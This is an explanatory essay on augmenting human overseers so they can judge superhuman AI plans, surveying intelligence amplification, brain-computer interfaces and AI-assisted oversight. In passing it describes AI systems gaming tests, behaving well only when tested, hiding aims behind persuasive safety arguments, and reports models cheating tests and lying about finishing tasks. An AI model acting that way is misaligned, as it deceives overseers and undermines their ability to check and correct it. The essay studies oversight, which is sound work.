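# Augmenting human overseers so that they can judge superhuman AI plans

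## Why a human overseer might need augmenting

Augmenting human overseers means raising the mental abilities of the people who supervise AI systems, so that they can judge work that would otherwise be beyond them. The proposed means range from drugs and genetic changes to brain implants and AI assistants that do part of a person's reasoning. Researchers were already writing about amplifying human intelligence in the 1950s, mostly as a way to solve harder problems. The newer, narrower aim is to help people oversee AI, because a system that outthinks its supervisors could propose a plan that none of them can assess but that someone must still approve or reject.

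An overseer is a person who must approve or reject what an AI system proposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. On this account, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it. Law and company rules can provide the control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but no law can give those people the understanding they need.

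Suppose an AI company asks its current model how to train a new one. The model returns a proposal containing a new training method, the code to run it, results from trying it on a series of small models, and a long argument that the successor will be safe. A human overseer has full authority to approve or reject the proposal. Now suppose the method is flawed because it rewards the successor for behaving well on tests, and a model capable enough to recognise a test can learn to behave well only on tests. The small models could not recognise tests, so the experiments did not reveal the flaw. Every result in the proposal is accurate, and the overseer would have to work out for herself that the results don't hold for a model of the successor's size. A good researcher might catch this flaw, which can be explained in two sentences. The greater worry is a similar flaw that can only be understood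 using ideas nobody has had yet.

### The evaluation gap

A superhuman plan is one whose merits no unaided person can reliably judge, even with ample time. The evaluation gap is the difference between what judging a plan requires and what the overseer can do. Having too many plans to check is a separate problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a better AI generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers at little extra cost, while someone still has to check each paper individually. More staff could in principle clear that backlog, but they may not close an evaluation gap.

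Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about using AI to do safety research, gives an example of how little it can help to add more evaluators. A giant team of average crowd workers would be badly placed to evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the job into small tasks and had AI systems debate the hard points in front of them. Human string theorists might be in the same position with string theory that an AI system produced at a superhuman level. The gap between the work and the people evaluating it is therefore not unique to AI, and it depends on the evaluators' abilities, which makes it tempting to augment them.

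An overseer who cannot judge a plan might try to judge its source instead, as most readers of a physics textbook rely on the authors' reputation rather than check the derivations. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story like that. If Bob were a superintelligence, the detail would be very weak evidence. Similarly, the overseer in the successor case can treat a clear, thorough safety argument as good evidence only if the system could not have produced an equally clear and thorough argument that was wrong. Evidence about the system's motives would help her, but a system with hidden aims could distort that evidence too.

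### When checking is easier than devising

Checking is often easy, and if it always were, human overseers would have little need of augmenting. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, but confirming a finished grid is trivial, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. In mathematics, a program called Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a person can accept a theorem without being able to follow the argument for it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program. The post warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests of its own before anyone relies on it. Once the code passes them, a person has far less to check.

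A finished sudoku grid contains everything needed to confirm it, but an overseer can't confirm the claim "this successor will be safe" in the same way, because it covers every situation the successor will ever meet. No number of good cases can establish the claim, since a single bad one would refute it. Computer scientists use the name NP for a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and much of the intuition that checking a solution is easier than devising one comes from these problems. Safety claims this broad need not belong to that class. In another of Wei's examples, writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while almost anyone can quickly tell whether the site works. But a working site can still have a security hole in its code that no visitor would notice.

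The successor plan is harder to judge by its results than the website. A flaw in the plan would not become visible until the successor had been built and perhaps had run for months. By then it might be too late to try again. Engineers can restart an ordinary training run that a bad method has spoiled, losing some time, but Carlsmith warns that a critical flaw in a safety case (the argument that a system will not behave catastrophically) might leave no second chance.

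Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it, and the categories fit the proposal on the overseer's desk quite well. Part of the proposal is a claim about a number, such as that the method cuts the cost of training by a fifth, and she can have someone measure that. Part of it is ordinary experimental science, so she can ask for the small-model experiments to be repeated with different tests. The rest is the argument that results from small models will carry over to a much larger one. More experiments can inform that argument, but until the larger model exists, judging it depends a good deal on thinking hard. People have made less progress with that method, in philosophy for example, than they have in physics or biology, and safety researchers still disagree about which existing work in their own field is good.

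Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He thinks AI systems could do a huge amount of the testable safety research first, and that the results would improve the tools for judging the rest. If he is right, the gap in the successor case may shrink before anyone alters a brain. But he is hopeful about research at the level of the best human experts, and he regards strongly superhuman work as substantially harder to evaluate.

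### Simplify, teach or augment

One response to the gap is to simplify the plan. The company could accept only proposals that a person can check, or require the AI system to break each proposal into parts that a person can check one at a time. Breaking a problem up can save an enormous amount of work. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early theorist of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), gave an extreme example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), in which someone searches for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take a number of centuries too long to write across a page. If the searcher asks questions that each halve the number of remaining atoms, 243 questions are enough, because 2²⁴³ is more than 10⁷³. At one question a second, the search takes just over four minutes.

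But the trick works only on a problem that can be divided into parts. In one important case, which Ashby called reducible, a designer can set each part of a system correctly without regard to the others. The flaw in the successor plan comes from combining a test-based reward with a model that can recognise tests. The reward scheme and the tests each look reasonable, and the experiments are accurate, so an overseer who approved the pieces one by one would approve the whole plan. A rule that admits only checkable plans also gives up whatever the uncheckable ones had to offer.

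An overseer can be taught the concepts she needs to judge a superhuman plan, without changing the plan itself. The obvious teacher, and perhaps the only one, is the AI system that produced the plan. Suppose she can't find a flaw in the plan without understanding how models come to recognise tests. The system could teach her accurately about the reward scheme but never cover that topic, leaving her better informed but no closer to finding the flaw. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the system's training might never have made the missing topic salient.

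Cognitive augmentation is any change to a person's brain or tools that improves their ability to work things out, as distinct from teaching them particular concepts. What a lesson adds depends on its content, and so on whoever chose that content. A gain in general ability still helps the overseer when the next plan comes from a different AI system and covers a subject nobody prepared her for. It may also let her notice that her lessons leave something out. She still has to learn things, because even a brilliant person who knew nothing of machine learning could not immediately judge the successor plan, but she could choose her own reading.

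Some proposals would augment overseers by altering the brain itself, through nootropics (drugs or supplements taken to improve thinking) or genetics. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain that preserves its abilities and motives, belongs in the same group because a human mind still does the judging. Carlsmith treats such "enhanced human labor" as a fallback in case neither ordinary people nor AI systems at the level of top human researchers can make superintelligence safe. He is drawn to it because enhanced people might have human-like values by default, but worries that developing the enhancements may require slowing AI development for too long.

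Other routes connect the brain to something outside it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. The remaining routes leave the brain as it is and add AI tools to the thinking process. In AI-integrated cognition, an AI system does part of the perceiving, recalling, reasoning or judging. The distinction between augmenting and teaching is less clear here, because an assistant that flags problems while the overseer reads increases what she can work out but also selects what she sees. To the extent that it selects, she again depends on someone else's choice of lesson. An implant wired to an AI model would combine both kinds of route and have the same problem.

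### From Ashby to Engelbart

Much of the vocabulary comes from Ashby. In the same year as his textbook, he published an essay called "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* explained the idea to the public by comparing it to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. Ashby thought that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting a right answer from all the possible ones. Candidates are easy to generate, since any random sequence will contain all the answers if it is long enough, but the ability to select a right one is scarce. The overseer is therefore in an odd position, because the AI system has supplied the candidate and her job is the selection, which she does by deciding whether to veto it.

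Ashby thought that people could amplify the power of selection, and gave the example of keeping a water bath at a set temperature. This might take 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warmer and cooler, or 36,500 binary choices a year. If someone can build a thermostat by making 1,000 such choices, they have multiplied their effort about 36 times over the year. But an amplifier has to draw its output from a supply elsewhere. Ashby compared all amplifiers to a boy who manages heavy loads only because his father does the lifting. He advised the designer of a crane to remember this, and the user to forget it and get on with loading ships. The crane's user can forget it because the coal that drives the crane does not affect which cargo is safe to load. An overseer cannot forget it as comfortably, since an AI system that supplies part of her judgement may well affect what she concludes.

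In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would be coupled very tightly within not too many years. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that work, while people would set the goals, determine the criteria and "perform the evaluations". This division of labour works only if people can evaluate what the machine contributes. Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and allowed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Someone overseeing a superhuman AI plan is working late in that partnership, when the evaluation left to people has become the hard part of the work.

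Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, took up the term "intelligence amplification" in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He traced the term to Ashby and had at first rejected it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a person together with artifacts, language, methods and training, rather than raise anyone's native intelligence. To see how much such aids matter, his group fastened a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and Engelbart wondered how record keeping and long calculation would have developed if people had never had anything better. His idea of augmentation is broader than the definition above because it includes training, but it shares that definition's emphasis on general capability. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, explicitly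 set aside "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

Engelbart was explicit that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, which includes both the person and the means that assist her. If so, when a heavily assisted overseer approves the successor plan, the approval presumably belongs to that whole system too, and not to her alone.

### Four positions

How much this matters depends on what one expects augmentation to do. Some people want humans to become smarter before they have to judge superhuman plans, through strong intelligence amplification (a gain in general problem-solving ability of about 30 IQ points or more). Advocates of brain-computer interfaces would connect brains directly to computers so that people can keep up with AI by thinking together with it. A third group favours amplified oversight, which uses AI to extend a person's ability to judge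 AI output. Jan Leike gives the reason in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Sceptics reply that overseers would then have to trust the augmenting technology instead of the plan. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this worry precise for AI that checks AI, arguing that if both fail in the same ways, measured oversight can look stable while actual oversight gets worse.

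## The case for making people smarter first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think people should become considerably smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want smarter people mainly so that someone can solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its builders intended.

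Proponents argue that today's researchers cannot tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that merely seems right, and cannot check a solution that an AI system proposes. They think that people somewhat smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to tell the difference, and that such people would start out with human motives, which AI systems lack.

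Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to design a safe superintelligence themselves, not just approve or reject what an AI system proposes. To do that, they would have to know whether a design works before anyone tries it. The overseer reviewing the successor plan needs the same ability, which she could use on an AI system's proposals as well as her own.

### Real solutions and convincing ones

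The alchemists were trying to do something possible, since nuclear physics now lets us turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares think that knowing how to do it should feel different from wrongly believing that one knows, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the book's supplement, discusses the half-dozen plans for survival that safety researchers at AI companies have put forward. The number of plans doesn't show that at least one has a chance, because if alchemists in the year 1100 had come up with half a dozen plans for making gold, every one would have failed.

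The comparison works only if alignment research is as immature as alchemy was. One critic of the book thinks it is more like raising an army that won't stage a coup. Nobody finds it mysterious that soldiers sometimes disobey, and plenty of tests give moderately promising evidence that they usually won't. The hard part is knowing whether their training will hold in circumstances nobody has tested. This view is more hopeful, because researchers would at least understand the problem, but the overseer still couldn't tell whether the successor model is safe.

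Some researchers think that alignment is mostly under control. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If they are right, nobody needs enhancing for this purpose. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who also know the field, have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Some well-informed people must therefore be confident and badly wrong, as one would expect if researchers can't recognise a solution when they see one.

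Some researchers outside MIRI are also pessimistic about checking alignment research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test on today's model reveals about a more advanced one. At any given moment the field's results might be mostly right or mostly wrong, and researchers "may be unable to distinguish between the two".

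Handing the research to AI systems could make this worse, according to Bowkis and colleagues, even if the systems have no hidden aims. Developers train them on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Some mistakes would also be unlike those a person makes. An AI agent might put a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Current systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The paper supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the problem but proposes a different remedy, which is to train AI agents to do the hard-to-check tasks reliably.

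Another reason Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can do the work is that a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Yudkowsky often illustrates this with his dispute with Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. He says that both of them are honest and human, yet after ten years the people following the argument still could not work out whom to believe. They would presumably do no better with an AI system that might be lying. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that without a mature science of AI, it is also prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones.

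### Why calibration matters more than output

In most sciences, bad judgement is tolerable because later experiments expose the mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. They lost some years, but a comparable mistake about a superintelligence might leave no second chance. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT, a writer who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), calls such problems "one-shot". He argues that they require foresight and theoretical understanding, because we can't try everything to see what works.

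When the first attempt at aligning a superintelligence has to succeed, knowing which ideas will work can matter more than having many of them. Suppose one researcher has twenty ideas, four of which would work, but she can't tell which four. Another has five ideas, only one of which would work, and he knows which one it is. If they could test their ideas safely, she would be more useful, since she would end up with four working methods and he would have one. If the first attempt has to succeed, he is more useful, because he will choose an idea that works and she has only a one-in-five chance of doing so.

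The second researcher's advantage is better calibration. When a well-calibrated person is 90% sure of things, about 90% of them turn out to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. These people would still make many mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

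An overseer who was well calibrated but no smarter would know how unsure she ought to be about the successor plan, so she would reject it. She would probably reject every other superhuman plan too, which would be safe, but nobody would benefit from the plans. She also needs enough ability to become justifiably sure of some of them, so the proposal is to raise intelligence as well as train people out of overconfidence.

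Einstein is the main example of what such ability might look like. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he reached general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. But Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that other people could test relativity's predictions, so he doesn't class it with research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Einstein also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. He could reach a right answer early, but he could not always tell his right ideas from his wrong ones. Presumably this is why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people smarter than Einstein. Nobody has met such a person, so their claims about calibration at that level are conjecture.

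### Human motives

Yudkowsky does not expect intelligence to bring good values. He co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence means greater morality. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recounts that he later decided he had been completely wrong. He is hopeful about enhanced people because he and Soares expect their motives to stay human. The enhancement would be modest, and they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

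On the If Anyone Builds It site, they grant that it is reasonable to worry about enhanced people seizing power. They propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and having them work in an institution with sensible incentives. They consider this difficult but far more feasible than controlling a superintelligence whose drives nobody understands.

Carlsmith is less reassured by human motives, even if they survive the enhancement. He suspects that people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because society limits what any individual can do. There is no long record of people routinely turning down the chance to take over when they were likely to succeed. He thinks people may be fairly nice by default, but they are not especially willing to let others switch them off or modify them. He would not assume that enhanced researchers were safe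 if they had the kinds of options that worry people about advanced AI.

### Halting AI first

Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". Governments would first halt frontier AI development. People would then find ways to enhance human intelligence, and many enhanced researchers would work on alignment for years or decades. According to MIRI, he and Soares think humanity should not even attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability.

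Yudkowsky and Soares state that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". If AI-assisted medicine produced people well past Einstein's level while the AI companies carried on, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even those people could design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. Nor do they claim that enhanced researchers could win a race that ended six years from now. They present enhancement as the most promising of several things to try during a halt in AI development, but they are unsure that it would work at all and say they are not experts in the biotechnology.

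The pause would need to be long, especially if the enhancement were genetic and the future researchers first had to grow up. TsviBT agrees that a pause is the top priority, but argues in *New cause area* that people would need a way out of it, since it might not last forever. He guesses that finding one in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) by roughly one percentage point.

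Carlsmith describes enhanced human labor more neutrally, as one of several "waystations", or milestones that would make the rest of the route to safe superintelligence easier. Others include a global pause, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, and a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI models. He notes that MIRI's leaders would start with a pause and then move to enhanced labor, but that people can work towards several waystations at once, and that one can help with another. For instance, a narrow "scientist AI" might help to develop whole brain emulation, the only kind of enhanced labor he knows of that wouldn't be limited by the slowness of biological brains.

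He supports cautious and ethical work on enhancement, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that work or on a long pause, and he puts more effort into arguing for automating alignment research. He allows in a footnote that with a great deal of time, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the labor people trust most, which might well mean enhanced humans. A good part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about whether the world will pause AI development for long enough.

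### Seven standard deviations

TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the target for human intelligence at seven standard deviations (SD) above the mean, or 105 IQ points above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion reaches six SD above the mean, and about one in a trillion reaches seven. Among the roughly eight billion people alive, about eight should reach six SD, and probably nobody reaches seven.

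TsviBT thinks that making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities) turn out well will probably require solving philosophical problems. He doubts that the present population could solve them in the few decades available, so he wants to create people slightly smarter than anyone now living. He doesn't aim higher because changing the process that creates people carries risks. Most of the usual suggestions fall well short of his goal. He calls nootropics and brain-computer interfaces "weaksauce" and answers "no" to using language models.

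The target is an absolute level, so someone who started four SD above the mean would need another 45 points. It specifies how rare the ability should be, but nobody knows what a person that rare could do. Few people have tried to solve the alignment problem, and a commenter on MIRI's strategy update guesses that only ten to twenty have developed original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compares them to the physicists of the late 1800s. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity before Einstein did, but were too committed to traditional ideas about space and time to take the last step. If alignment research is stuck in the same way, recruiting people who think differently might help more than raising anyone's IQ.

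TsviBT also makes a general argument, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test, that greater intelligence would probably reduce existential risk from AGI. Under this test, someone who objects to raising a quantity must say whether they would rather lower it and, if not, why the present level should be the best one. TsviBT argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it isn't very plausible that the present level of intelligence is the best possible.

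He admits that this is not really a proof, and he gives a reply to it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects arguments against his position. The reply is that institutions, including whatever ability they have to control dangerous technology, have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change in human ability could upset that. The first answer in the test is also open to doubt. If the people who build frontier AI were less clever, they might build it more slowly, which TsviBT would regard as safer. The test is more convincing when applied only to overseers, because nobody would expect less clever overseers to be better judges of superhuman plans.

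### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

Enhancement might speed up the research that makes oversight necessary. TsviBT expects enhanced people to speed up speculative work on new ways of building AI more than today's large training runs, because the speculative work is short of difficult new ideas, while the large runs depend relatively heavily on money and computing power. Speculative work is also harder to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers, whereas governments can find a large data centre by its energy use and chips.

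Alignment research would probably gain less than capabilities research from the same increase in brainpower. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments to see what works, and they can combine a new training method with many existing designs. The most important alignment problems mostly appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. Progress on them often means learning why an approach can't work, so newcomers have to learn the known obstacles before they can do anything useful. Alignment work also depends more on patience and wisdom, which are less closely related to IQ. TsviBT points out that even if both kinds of research sped up equally, the dangerous system would still come first, and it would arrive sooner.

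He has several replies of uneven strength, mostly in the earlier essay. One is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can easily injure a patient, but performing a helpful operation takes a great deal of knowledge, so added intelligence should favour the surgeon. But work that needs more intelligence doesn't necessarily gain more from it, and his own account of the two kinds of research suggests that alignment gains less. Another reply is that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing that is a hard problem that also takes intelligence. That may be true in the long run, but in the meantime more clever people would go into the dangerous work.

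TsviBT also suggests that smarter AI developers would see the danger for themselves and stop, much as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. A commenter on his second essay objected that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. TsviBT replied that he was still thinking this through. He expected that he would still value enhancement highly, but would put more weight on other traits and on the environment where enhanced children would grow up.

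A halt to frontier AI would answer much of the objection, since it would stop the large training runs before anyone was enhanced. It would do less about speculative research on ordinary computers, where enhanced people might make the most difference. The strength of the objection also depends on who is enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a "crack team" of carefully chosen researchers, few of whom would presumably leave to build AI on their own. TsviBT assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Open access would spread the new ability more widely, which eases the worry about a power grab, but it would also give AI developers more talented people to hire. That may be another reason for him to aim as high as seven SD, since he says that alignment benefits mainly from extremely smart people, while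 work on AI capabilities also benefits from people who are only somewhat smarter.

### Why would enhanced people succeed where AI researchers failed?

Carlsmith would fall back on enhanced people partly in case even safe AI systems that do research at least as well as top human experts could not solve the alignment problem. But he notes in a footnote that anyone who expects those systems to fail needs some explanation of why enhanced people would do better. Enhanced people would also be slower than the AI systems and impossible to copy, unless they were emulations.

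If the AI researchers Carlsmith has in mind really were safe, it is hard to see what enhanced people would add. Enhanced people might be smarter than top experts, or better calibrated, but the AI researchers might also be better than top experts, and a trustworthy one could be well calibrated too.

Yudkowsky and Soares would more likely deny that anyone could get that far. They think developers can't tell whether an AI researcher is trustworthy or whether its proposals are correct. Carlsmith, too, is drawn to enhancement because enhanced people are likely to have human-like values. So the case for enhancing people seems to rest more on their being easier to trust than on their being better at the research. If someone found a reliable way to verify such an AI's motives, much of that case would disappear.

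Enhanced people might fail too. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), written for a $2–4 million round of human enhancement grants, TsviBT says that more brainpower would give people a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance". But if the enhanced researchers were as well calibrated as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, they would at least know they had failed and could advise everyone else to keep the halt in place.

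## The case for connecting brains to computers

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both lead companies that build AI, have argued that people should join with AI to keep up with it. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, theirs doesn't start with a long halt. Silicon Valley calls the result "the Merge", which Vance's Life magazine cover story *The Merge* describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a research lab that has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

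Roughly, the argument is that people communicate with computers very slowly, by speaking and typing, and that a much faster link would make an AI system an extension of the person using it. The system would then supposedly share that person's aims, so people linked to AI could keep up with it and would have less to fear from it. Neither man says much about someone who has to approve or reject a plan. But if the argument is sound, the overseer reviewing the successor plan would be part of a system that would otherwise outthink her.

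### Speech and typing as the bottleneck

Musk gave a recent version of the argument to Chinese state television on 23 September 2026, as 快科技 reported in *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) ("Musk: betting the next ten years on human bandwidth"). He said that people communicate at about 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange a trillion bits per second. He compared an AI that fast talking to a person with a person talking to a tree. He thinks this would be a problem even if the AI were friendly and willing to serve people, and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines.

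Musk explained the bottleneck more fully in 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. A speaker has to compress a concept into a few syllables and hope that the listener unpacks them into something similar, and a good deal is lost. Musk thought that implants might carry a megabit (a million bits) per second within about five years. He now concedes that current devices are far from the link he imagines. His figure for a computer is a trillion bits per second, and even with a megabit link, a person would need more than eleven days to send what the computer could send in one second.

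It isn't clear that an overseer needs to send much. Her verdict on the successor plan is a single bit, approve or reject, which she could transmit in a hundredth of a second at Musk's peak rate. She is slow because she has to work out which verdict is right. Musk acknowledges that compression may help thinking, since it forces people to pick out what matters most, and he expects people with faster links to become more verbose. An overseer who has to put her objection into two sentences may realize while writing them that it is mistaken.

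Musk has a better case when the problem is that an AI system misunderstands what someone wants. A friendly system that receives only a few words must guess the rest, and it could guess better if it received more. OpenAI gives a similar reason for backing Merge Labs in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), writing that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent". Expressing intent more directly might reduce the number of bad plans that reach an overseer. But misunderstanding didn't cause the flaw in the successor plan, since the AI company wanted a safe successor and told the system so.

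### Making AI part of the person

Musk divides the mind into layers. The limbic system, which he considers the primitive part of the brain, supplies desires such as hunger. The cortex thinks and plans. It is much smarter than the limbic system but works largely to keep it happy. Phones and laptops already form a third layer that serves the other two, which in his view makes people cyborgs. AI would extend this third layer, and people would remain useful to it as a "source of will". He suggested to Fridman that in a benign future, AI might be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

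He has used the comparison since at least 2017, when he told the writer Tim Urban that with a tight enough link, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, quotes Urban's account of how this would feel. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", a person would think "I got it" when the AI solved a problem. A disagreement with the AI would feel like an argument with oneself.

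Some people are now building towards this. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains why she joined Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. She imagines that by 2035 her AI will feel like "a sixth sense and another limb", and that when she wonders about a problem, she will get flashes of intuition and derive the answer. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil became an adviser to the BCI startup Subsense in September. Kurzweil, a futurist, predicted in 2005 that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

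In *The Merge* (2017), Altman reaches a similar conclusion from a worry about conflict. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so everyone should want to be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His more recent statements are milder. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) contrasts this with his earlier talk of designing our own descendants. Alex Blania, his co-founder at Merge Labs, gave a reason for wanting the device that has little to do with safety. He told Core Memory that a device linking people to AI is as important as AGI itself, because it would make the technology meaningful to us.

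Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, comes closer to the overseer's problem. He writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he finds it hard to imagine how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies, including a faster merging of humans and machines.

### Enhancement, merging and data

The philosopher Robert Long divides the ways brain-computer interfaces might help with AI into enhancement, merging and aid to alignment. The last mostly means collecting data from brains to train AI systems better. A single device could serve all three purposes, but each would do something quite different for someone judging a superhuman plan.

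Enhancing the overseer is the most direct way to get a better judge. Niplav suggests that an implant might let people look up facts mid-conversation, remember more reliably, or hold about eleven items in mind at once instead of seven. More working memory might well help the overseer in the successor case, where the flaw appears only when she considers several parts of the plan together. Niplav also imagines people sending each other whole mental models instead of explaining them. This is closer to teaching than to enhancement, and if the AI system sent the mental model, the overseer would again depend on what it chose to teach her.

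Data for alignment would improve the AI system but not the overseer. For example, a system could show people possible outcomes, read from their brains how desirable they found each one, and then look for ways to bring about the ones they liked most. Such a signal could be richer than a click on "approve", but it can't contain anything the person has failed to notice. If the overseer likes the successor plan because she hasn't seen the flaw, even a detailed recording of her brain will show that she likes it. The data might still make AI systems more trustworthy in general, so that less depends on her.

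It is harder to say whether merging a person with an AI system would improve oversight. A person joined to a trustworthy system might judge plans very well, though the system would do much of the judging. If the system isn't trustworthy, merging makes it part of the process that was supposed to catch its mistakes.

### A workshop and a roadmap

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours discussing whether neurotechnology could help with alignment. Sumner Norman, who later co-founded Merge Labs, was apparently one of the organisers, and David Dalrymple gave the opening talk. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the participants sorted their ideas into six groups. Three were mainly about learning from people: extracting human knowledge with BCIs, studying how humans form values, and using brain signals to reward AI systems. The others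 were general enhancement, whole brain emulation and "cyborgism", which includes interleaving a person's thinking with an AI system's.

The participants then split up to rank the six groups of approaches by feasibility, time required and impact. The approaches they expected to help most also looked the least feasible and the slowest. The exception was cyborgism, which they thought might also be slow and difficult but didn't expect to help as much. Cyborgism is the group closest to what Musk and Altman describe. Its low impact ranking doesn't just reflect doubts about the hardware, because the people ranking impact were told to assume that each approach would succeed.

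The exercise lasted only two hours, so its results deserve little weight. Participants chose which ranking to work on, and no one chose cost, so the organisers quickly filled that one in themselves. One commenter on the write-up thought cyborgism was underrated, since tools that help with demanding thought would speed up every other kind of alignment research, and companies could sell them in the meantime. That argument applies at least as well to AI assistants on an ordinary screen. The participants also worried that the hardware would arrive after AGI.

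Tom Burns, a researcher with a background in neuroscience who has also worked with the AI safety organisation Timaeus, examined whether BCIs could support real-time human oversight and faster intervention within five years. In his Foresight Institute talk, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, he considered technical and economic feasibility and aimed to draw up a research roadmap.

Faster intervention would help when a person can recognise a problem but can't react in time. Someone supervising an AI agent working on a company's servers might know at once that it shouldn't delete the backups, and an implant might let her stop it before it finished. To help an overseer judge a superhuman plan, an implant would have to improve what she can understand as well as how quickly she responds.

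### What would a merge be?

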